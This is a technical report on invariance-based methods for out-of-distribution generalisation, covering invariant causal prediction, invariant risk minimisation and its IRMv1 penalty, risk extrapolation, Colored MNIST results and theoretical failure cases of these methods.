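# Invariance-based methods for out-of-distribution generalisation and their use in learning from heterogeneous data sources

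## Why pooling data from different sources can mislead a model

Invariance-based methods are machine-learning techniques that train a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a new one. The sources might be hospitals, countries, cameras or the phones of different users. Usually, their data are pooled and one model is fitted to all of it. This works well when new data resemble the pool. When they don't, accuracy can fall sharply, because some of the patterns in the pool held only for the sources in it. Invariance-based methods keep track of which source each example came from, and use the differences between sources to find the patterns that hold in all of them.

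Camera traps, which photograph any animal that triggers them, give an unusually clear measure of how much accuracy a model can lose at new locations. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained an image classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those ten and at nine others. It misclassified 19% of the animal pictures at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The species appeared in similar proportions at both, so the change in background and lighting probably caused the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high.

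Larger models still have this problem. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that after some extra training on African camera-trap pictures, CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, reached 84.77% accuracy on African pictures and 16.17% on American ones. The two continents do not have the same animals, so this comparison is less clean than the one within the Southwest. Similarly, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) traces some of the confident errors of language models to accidental associations in their training text, and these errors persist as the models grow.

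### Basic definitions

A model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into a prediction of a label $y$, such as "cow". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far a prediction is from the true label. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the whole probability distribution from which examples come. Nobody has access to that distribution, only to a sample of $n$ examples from it, so the usual approach is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on the sample:

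$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way to train a model and the baseline for the rest of this report. Neural networks are trained this way in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

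An environment (often called a "domain") is a body of data collected under one set of conditions, and so with its own distribution. Here, each data source, such as one hospital's scans or one country's photographs, counts as one environment. The risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$, its expected loss on examples from that environment. Distribution shift means that the test data follow a different distribution from the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well despite this shift.

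A feature is any property of the input that a model can use. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training environments, but its relation to the label changes in other environments.

### Cows, camels and what shuffling removes

The field's standard example comes from a test of a commercial image tagger. Beery and colleagues gave it a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For each of two pictures of cows on a beach, its top five labels did not include "cow".

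*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". A network that does this fails on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

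Now suppose that the pictures come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other 90% do. The shape of a cow predicts "cow" equally well in both countries. Grass also predicts "cow" in both, but more strongly in one than in the other, and that difference is the evidence that grass is a shortcut.

Pooling data can hide differences between sources. Suppose a dataset combines equal numbers of cow pictures from two countries, and 85% of the cows stand on grass. The share could be 85% in both countries, or 70% in one and 100% in the other. Once the pictures are shuffled together without a record of their origin, no algorithm can tell a stable 85% from an average of two unequal shares. Yet shuffling is common practice in machine learning. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the popular MNIST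 dataset was made by mixing those writers so that the training and test sets would look alike.

In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) points out a weakness in the cow example. Shape identifies a cow every time and grass only 80% or 90% of the time, so with unlimited data a model trained by ERM would rely on shape. The network goes wrong because its data are finite and it has more parameters than examples. The example could therefore suggest that more data would be enough to fix the problem.

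It isn't always. The thesis also has an example in which the shortcut really is the better predictor in every training environment:

- $X_1$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
- $Y = X_1$ plus fresh noise of variance 1.
- $X_2 = \beta Y$ plus fresh noise of variance 1, where $\beta$ depends on the environment.

Suppose $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ with coefficient $\beta$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. With equal and unlimited amounts of data from the two, ERM with squared loss learns the predictor $0.18X_1 + 0.05X_2$ (approximately), which has a mean squared error of about 0.18. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives an error of 1, so including $X_2$ greatly reduces the training error. In a new environment with $\beta = -200$, however, the pooled model's error is about 277, while the error of the predictor that uses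 only $X_1$ is still 1.

Pooling can even create a shortcut that no single source contained. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses four public collections of chest X-rays and treats each as a hospital. Disease rates differ between them. For example, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. Neural networks easily recognise a hospital from artefacts in its images, and in the pooled data this helps them predict who is ill, which it could not do if all the images came from one hospital.

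Compton and colleagues trained models on images from one hospital, then added images from a second, and tested both versions on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups formed by hospital and presence of disease. Adding the second hospital's data lowered it in 43% of the settings, even though the test included that hospital. In 37 of the 47 cases of decline, accuracy rose on the images where guessing the diagnosis from the hospital gives the right answer and fell on the rest, which is strong evidence that the models were using this shortcut. When the researchers held the total amount of training data fixed, the share of settings that got worse rose to 51%. Discarding images until the two hospitals' disease rates matched helped in some cases but not in others.

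### The goal: a low risk in the worst environment

To compare methods one needs a definition of success. Arjovsky and colleagues use the worst case:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment the model might meet, observed or not. The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$ are a small part of it. In the cow example, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ covers every possible mix of grass and beach. In the numerical example, it covers every value of $\beta$, so the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk is $X_1$ by itself. Any nonzero weight on $X_2$ produces an error that grows without limit as $\beta$ does.

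This standard is demanding and not obviously correct. One very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and hide differences between models in all the others. Arjovsky also grants that the average over future environments would be a sensible target if we knew how likely each one was. If the training environments are independent draws from the same pool as the future ones, and nothing else is known about them, ERM is essentially the best method for that average.

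Aiming at the worst case can also reduce accuracy. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give the cow example with 95% of animals on their usual background in one environment and 70% in the other. An invariant model ignores the background. That is the right choice if every cow in the next environment stands on sand, but it can make the model less accurate wherever more than half of the animals are still on their usual background. Someone who expects only mild shifts may be better off with a model that uses the background.

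Whatever the target, some assumption has to connect $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ to $\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}$, since no method can prepare a model for environments unrelated to its training data. Invariance-based methods assume that a relation that holds across the training environments will also hold across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain generalisation from unsupervised domain adaptation by the data available during training. In domain generalisation, the learner trains on labelled data from several environments and sees nothing from the test environment. In unsupervised domain adaptation, it also sees unlabelled inputs from the test environment, such as a new hospital's X-rays without the diagnoses. Adaptation is easier because the learner can observe how the new inputs differ, so a good result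 there does not show that a method will do well at domain generalisation.

### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of searching for stable relations came into this field from statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from a property of causal mechanisms. The distribution of a target variable given all of its direct causes stays the same when somebody intervenes on other variables, including those causes. Only an intervention on the target itself changes this distribution. In the numerical example, changing $\beta$ alters how $X_2$ depends on $Y$ but not how $Y$ depends on $X_1$.

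Invariant causal prediction uses invariance across environments to identify the direct causes of a target. For every subset of the input variables, it tests whether a regression of the target on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments. It returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass. The true set of direct causes passes with high probability, and when it does, every variable returned is a direct cause. So if each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method returns a false cause at most 5% of the time. The basic version assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

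The example shows the caution behind this guarantee. When only $\beta$ changes, $X_1$ passes, but so does the empty subset, because $Y$ on its own has the same distribution in both environments. The two subsets have no variables in common, so the method returns nothing. In a second version of the example, Arjovsky lets the mean of $X_1$ differ as well, with a value of 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The average of $Y$ then differs too, so the empty subset fails. Every subset containing $X_2$ also fails, because the coefficient on $X_2$ is about 0.10 in one environment and 0.05 in the other. This leaves $X_1$ as the only subset that passes.

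The method therefore identifies no causes from a single environment, and each further environment can only add to the causes it finds. Peters and colleagues describe merging environments as a trade-off in which larger samples give the tests more statistical power but fewer causes remain identifiable.

None of this carries over to photographs. The number of subsets doubles with every variable, and an image 224 pixels on each side has 50,176 pixels, which makes for a number of subsets some 15,000 digits long. Limiting the size of the subsets, or screening the variables first, helps with moderately sized problems. No clever algorithm is likely to rescue the general case, because Gu and colleagues proved that merely deciding whether a useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relations. (Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard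 problem in a reasonable time.)

A bigger obstacle than speed is that no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label, because a pixel in the top left corner can be part of a cow in one picture and part of the sky in the next. The invariant quantity is something like the shape of a cow, which a model has to compute from the pixels before anyone can test it for invariance.

### Two rival approaches

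Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), replaces the average training loss with the loss of the group whose current loss is highest. It requires a group label for every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. ERM's accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group, and GroupDRO with a strong penalty on large parameters raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. The penalty matters because a network that fits every training example perfectly has no worst group left to improve. Even with the penalty, GroupDRO behaves like ERM with the groups reweighted, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, and no reweighting of the data from $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 20$ removes the model's weight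 on $X_2$.

Feature-distribution matching trains a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in every environment. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) presents the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which adds a second classifier that predicts the environment from the features. DANN reverses the sign of this classifier's gradient so that training changes the features to make the environment harder to predict. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) built CORAL into neural networks by adding a penalty on the difference between the environments' feature covariances, which measure how features vary together. Both methods were first developed for domain adaptation, but in domain generalisation they match the training environments to one another.

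Matching features across environments can remove useful ones. When the mean of $X_1$ differs between environments, as in the second version of the example, a network that must give its features the same distribution in every environment has to discard $X_1$, the one input worth keeping. Likewise, if the proportion of cows in the pictures changes between environments, the network has to discard "cow shape". The way $Y$ depends on $X_1$ stays constant, and Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation to look for this kind of constant dependence in features that the network learns.

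## Invariant risk minimisation and its practical penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. The complete model is $w \circ \Phi$. In a neural network, $w$ is usually the last layer and $\Phi$ is everything before it. Arjovsky and colleagues call $w$ a classifier even when its output is a number rather than a class. They aim to find a representation for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

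### The definition and the two-level problem

A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if some classifier $w$ satisfies

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

In other words, if we fixed $\Phi$ and looked for the best classifier in each environment separately, $w$ would be optimal every time.

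This condition has a simpler reading for squared loss and for cross-entropy, the standard loss in classification. With either of them, the best classifier predicts the average label of all examples that share the same features. The condition then says that this average is the same everywhere:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and any feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In the cow example, the shape of the animal meets this condition and grass does not.

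Invariant risk minimisation requires only the average label, given the representation, to match across environments. It therefore allows labels to be noisier in one environment than in another, whereas invariant causal prediction does not.

Invariance alone is not enough. A representation that maps every input to the same value is invariant whenever the average label is the same in all environments, and it is useless. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

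$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) = \min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{in every training environment } e$$

This is a two-level problem because each constraint contains its own optimisation. Checking a candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier in every environment, and any change to $\Phi$ changes all of those classifiers.

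### A regression with two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with three variables. As in the earlier example, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, but this time the environments differ in their noise and not in the coefficient $\beta$:

- $X_1$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.
- $Y = X_1$ plus fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$.
- $X_2 = Y$ plus fresh noise of variance 1.

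The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Fitting a least-squares regression in each environment gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

With both inputs, the weight on $X_2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. It grows with $\sigma^2$ because $X_2$ always misses $Y$ by noise of variance 1, whereas $X_1$ misses it by noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Only the regression on $X_1$ has a coefficient that stays the same. (Invariant causal prediction would reject even this one, since its errors have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.)

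ERM keeps $X_2$ because it lowers the average risk. The best predictors here have the form $(1-b)X_1 + bX_2$, with risk $(1-b)^2\sigma^2 + b^2$. If the two environments contribute equal amounts of data, the average risk is $15(1-b)^2 + b^2$, which is lowest at $b = 15/16$, or about 0.94. The resulting predictor has a mean squared error of 0.92 in one environment and 0.96 in the other, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant predictor $X_1$.

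Worst-case training over the same two environments doesn't help. The risk rises with $\sigma^2$, so the noisier environment is always the worst, and the method fits that environment alone, with a weight of 0.95 on $X_2$. A common correction subtracts the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk so that noisy environments do not dominate. Here, the correction makes the quieter environment the worst, and the weight becomes 0.91. Every other weighting of the two environments gives a value between 0.91 and 0.95.

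These predictors do badly once the noise falls. At $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the ERM predictor has an error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for $X_1$. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to one million, the ERM predictor returns roughly 937,500 regardless of $Y$.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, replaces the constraints with a penalty that ordinary gradient descent can handle. Let $\mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ measure how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$. The training loss becomes

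$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. What remains is to choose $\mathbb{D}$.

An obvious candidate is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. With a linear classifier and squared loss, the best classifier has an explicit formula:

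$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]$$

The three-variable example shows why the distance to the best classifier is a bad penalty. Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ scales $X_2$, and the classifier $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. The representation is the invariant one at $c = 0$. When $c$ is small but nonzero, the best classifier has a large second weight to offset the small scale. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the squared distance from $w$ to the best classifier is about 1.7 at $c = 1$, 83 at $c = 0.1$ and 8,300 at $c = 0.01$, but 0 at exactly $c = 0$. Gradient descent on this penalty would increase $c$, moving away from the invariant solution.

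The matrix inverse causes this problem, and multiplying both sides of the formula by the matrix removes it. The new penalty measures how badly $w$ violates the resulting equation:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top] \, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e] \right\|^2$$

In the example, the penalty equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and has its minimum at $c = 0$. The expression inside the bars is half the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. The penalty therefore depends only on how steep the risk is at the current classifier, no longer on how far away the best one is, and it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

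Training can still reduce the penalty without changing any predictions. For example, halving all the features and doubling the classifier's weights cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this could bring the penalty of any predictor close to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance. In principle, this doesn't limit which predictors can be represented, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

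In fact, $w$ can simply be the number 1. For linear models with convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a predictor with weight vector $v$ is invariant under some representation if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. This condition concerns only the effect of scaling the whole predictor up or down, so a single multiplier is enough to check it. $\Phi$ now produces the prediction itself, and the final objective is

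$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and with $\lambda = 0$ the method is ERM with every environment weighted equally. In the second term, $w$ is a dummy classifier fixed at 1. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the risk in environment $e$. If it would, the classifier "multiply by 1" is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

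For squared loss, this gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)]$. The ERM predictor from the example has a gradient of 0.59 at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.59 at $\sigma^2 = 20$, so its predictions are slightly too large for the quieter environment and slightly too small for the noisier one. The gradient for $X_1$ is zero in both environments.

The predictor that always returns 0 also has a zero gradient, because rescaling its output still gives 0. No other linear predictor in the example has a zero gradient in both environments. The ordinary loss is lower for $X_1$ than for the zero predictor, with a total risk of 30 against 60. But a loss surface with two separate solutions is not convex, so the result of gradient descent can depend on where it starts.

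The argument also relies on the risk being convex in $w$, because otherwise a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum. Squared loss and cross-entropy are convex in $w$ when $w$ is linear. Arjovsky notes in his thesis that convexity generally fails for nonlinear classifiers, and leaves open how to enforce invariance for them.

Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average, so the penalty would partly measure noise. IRMv1 avoids this by computing the gradient on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the results. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which uses IRM as a baseline for language models, does the same by splitting each environment's examples into those at even and odd positions.

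### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated data, using versions of the three-variable example in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ have ten dimensions each. They tried eight set-ups, some with hidden common causes and some with the inputs scrambled together. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight.

Their best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, turns the MNIST images of handwritten digits into a two-class problem with a built-in shortcut. The researchers made each image in four steps:

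1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label to a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Because of the label noise in step 2, even a classifier that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Colour is therefore the better predictor in both training environments, just as $X_2$ is in the regression. The design needs the noise because ERM could otherwise solve the task given enough data, as in the cow example.

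A model that uses only colour, fitted to the pooled training data, predicts each label with 85% confidence. It is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so it is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. The gradient with respect to $w$ measures this kind of mismatch. A model that uses only shape predicts with 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The colour-only model still has the lower cross-entropy, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 19 before the shape-only model has the lower total objective.

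Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks and reported the average of ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM did far worse than guessing on the test images because it had learned to rely on colour. Krueger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that colour and shape cannot give more than 85% accuracy on the training data, so the network, which exceeded this, must have memorised some of the noisy labels.

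IRMv1 came within about six percentage points of the greyscale model, which receives no colour information, but it was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues compared how often the label was 1 among images with the same model output, and this frequency still differed between environments at extreme outputs, where there are few examples.

The test result also overstates IRM's performance, because researchers had tuned the settings on the test environment. In the DomainBed comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which can select models without using test data, IRM had no advantage over ERM on coloured digits. In a 2022 note on the paper's web page, Arjovsky and colleagues concede that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", but they think it is too early to give up.

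The same kind of controlled test works for text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, introduced an artificial shortcut into book reviews, news articles and film plots. The shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed at test time. They created it in three ways: by inserting words that depend on the label, by letting a hidden common cause influence both the words and the label, and by selecting which examples to keep. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it.

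IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data that resembled the training set, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points because it ignored a shortcut that still works there. These results show that the penalty can remove a shortcut when the environments are built to expose it, but they are much weaker evidence about how it performs on data sources that nobody designed for this purpose.

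### Choosing the penalty weight

In theory, the solutions of the penalised problem approach an invariant predictor as $\lambda$ grows, but they can do so slowly. In the three-variable example, the best predictor still has a weight of about 0.46 on $X_2$ at $\lambda = 100$, about 0.12 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and about 0.03 at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$. A small weight on $X_2$ lowers the ordinary loss noticeably and hardly affects the penalty, so some weight remains at any finite $\lambda$. The paper's sample code in effect uses $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

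Invariance penalties differ in their effect on a shortcut that a model relies on only slightly, according to *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026). Some, such as one that matches the average features of the environments, can remove the shortcut completely once their weight passes a finite threshold. Others only shrink it. The outcome depends on how quickly the penalty grows as the model starts to use the shortcut.

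When $\lambda$ is very large, the ordinary loss has almost no influence on training, and it is the only term that favours $X_1$ over the zero predictor. Krueger and colleagues found that if the penalty is strong before the network has learned any useful features, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction and prevents further learning.

Applying the penalty too late fails for a different reason. Once a network has memorised its training examples, its loss and gradients are near zero in every environment, so the penalty nearly vanishes even if the network relies on colour. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training with a small penalty weight for about 100 passes through the data, then raising it sharply just as the network began to memorise. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* likewise starts with a penalty weight of 1 and raises it during training, restarting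 the optimiser when the weight changes.

Even a well-timed penalty can remove too much. Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a more realistic shortcut, actors' names, which carry some real meaning as well as a spurious association. They found a trade-off between accuracy and invariance, and concluded that such features need a carefully calibrated penalty. A user without data from the new environment has no direct way to calibrate it.

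### Risk extrapolation: penalising unequal risks

Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) adds the variance of the environments' risks to the ordinary loss:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}} R^e(f) + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^e(f) : e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}\}\big)$$

The method needs only the loss in each environment, not a dummy classifier. On Colored MNIST, a network that relies on colour has a lower risk where colour matches 90% of the labels than where it matches 80%. A network that relies on shape has the same risk in both environments.

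Worst-case training protects against any mixture of the training environments, where each environment has a weight of at least zero. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, which extrapolates to environments that differ more than the observed ones do and gives risk extrapolation its name. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, a mixture stays between these values, while extrapolation can go down to 70%, 50% or 10%. Allowing ever larger negative weights eventually forces all the risks to be equal. The variance penalty has the same limit, and Krueger and colleagues found it more stable to train.

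Equalising risk across environments can mean raising the lowest risk, which is sometimes necessary for out-of-distribution generalisation. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% on the test environment, slightly better than IRMv1. Worst-case training, whose objective does not reward raising the lowest risk, reached 88.9% in training but only 22.3% on the test environment.

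V-REx and IRMv1 can nevertheless disagree completely. The following table applies both penalties to four predictors from the three-variable example, before multiplication by $\lambda$:

| Predictor | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Risk at $\sigma^2 = 20$ | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 10 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| ERM predictor | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.69 |
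| Always 0 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

V-REx favours the shortcut $X_2$ because $X_2$ differs from $Y$ by the same amount of noise in both environments, which makes its risks equal. The risks of $X_1$ are unequal only because $Y$ is harder to predict in one environment than in the other, and no model that uses only the causes of $Y$ could remove that difference. IRMv1 does not penalise $X_1$ for this difference, because the best multiplier for $X_1$ is 1 in both environments. It does penalise $X_2$, because the best multiplier for $X_2$ is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other.

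V-REx and IRMv1 no longer disagree if only the noise in $X_2$ varies between environments. Suppose its variance is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. A predictor with weight $b$ on $X_2$ then has an added error of $b^2$ in the first and $4b^2$ in the second, so the risks are equal only when $b = 0$. Both methods select the predictor that uses only $X_1$.

Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in the ten-dimensional simulations. In one set-up with varying noise in $X_2$, the mean squared error of the weights on $X_2$ was 0.001 for IRM and 0.008 for risk extrapolation. In the corresponding set-up with varying noise in $Y$, it was 0.10 for IRM and 19.15 for risk extrapolation. Subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk did not solve the problem.

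V-REx has the advantage over IRM under covariate shift, when the mix of inputs changes between environments. If that is the only change, the relation between the full input and the label is the same in every environment, so IRM has nothing to remove. V-REx can still have an effect, because a model with limited capacity or data may do worse on inputs that are common in one environment and rare in another.

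To test this, Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their proportions of the two classes, of particular digits or of particular shades. V-REx beat IRM in all three. They then tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the strong imbalances, IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx did in 4.4% of the trials with unequal classes, 23.7% with unequal digits and 2.0% with unequal shades. So most settings fail even where V-REx outperforms IRM, and finding a good one without test data is hard.

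## When the invariance penalty succeeds and when it fails

Mathematical work since 2020 has shown that IRM can fail even with good tuning, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Some of these failures come from IRM's principle, which is to choose the most accurate predictor that is invariant across the training environments. Others come from IRMv1, which only checks whether rescaling a model's output would lower its loss. Further failures appear only when data are limited. The cause matters because a better penalty can repair only the failures of IRMv1, and more examples can repair only those caused by small samples.

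### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model of classification. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and it determines the average values of two kinds of features, both with normally distributed noise:

- The invariant features have mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment.
- The spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, which depend on the environment $e$.

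The learner's input mixes these features without losing any information about them. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments, and there are $d_e$ spurious features.

When the mixing and the representation are both linear, IRM's solution is the best invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

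An example with two spurious features and two environments shows why. For $y = 1$, the features have means (3, 1) in the first environment and (1, 3) in the second. For $y = -1$, the means change sign, and every variance is 1. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does, because it has mean $4y$ and variance 2 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum can therefore be optimal in both.

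If we add one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common, a predictor that uses only the invariant feature is right 84% of the time. Adding the sum raises this to 99.9%, so IRM includes it. If the spurious means change to (−3, −1) in a new environment, the predictor that includes the sum is right only 1% of the time.

A third training environment with means (2, 1) would rule out the shortcut, because the sum has mean $3y$ there. No other weighted combination of the two features works in all three environments. In general, each new environment removes one dimension from the set of misleading combinations, leaving $d_e + 1 - E$. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious features than there are environments.

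This failure comes from the invariance principle itself, because the sum really is invariant across the two training environments. Neither a better penalty nor more examples from those environments would exclude it.

### Predictors that are invariant only on familiar data

Neural networks are not linear, and a flexible model can behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this to construct a predictor that almost satisfies the IRMv1 penalty but fails under distribution shift:

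1. Draw a ball in the space of spurious features around the mean of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, use all the features, with the weights that ERM would give them.

With 100 spurious features of variance 1, a typical example lies at a distance of about 10 from its mean. At most about four examples in a million fall outside a ball of radius 14 around that mean. The penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is almost zero. But if the spurious means in a new environment are far from all the training means, nearly every example there falls outside the balls, and the model makes the same predictions as ERM. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is also reversed strongly enough, the model gets about 97.5% of the examples wrong.

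The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and nearly minimises the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. The exact IRM constraint excludes the predictor only because a few training examples fall outside the balls, and observing them would take a sample that grows exponentially with the number of spurious features. The problem is again the principle, since invariance on the training data does not restrict what a flexible model does elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar methods.

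A network can also avoid the constraint by giving each environment its own feature values, because IRM compares average labels only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. Suppose 90% of the examples have label 1 in one environment and 10% do in the other. A representation that encodes only the environment takes a different value in each, so there is nothing to compare. The resulting predictor is right 90% of the time in both environments, and its confidence matches its accuracy, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

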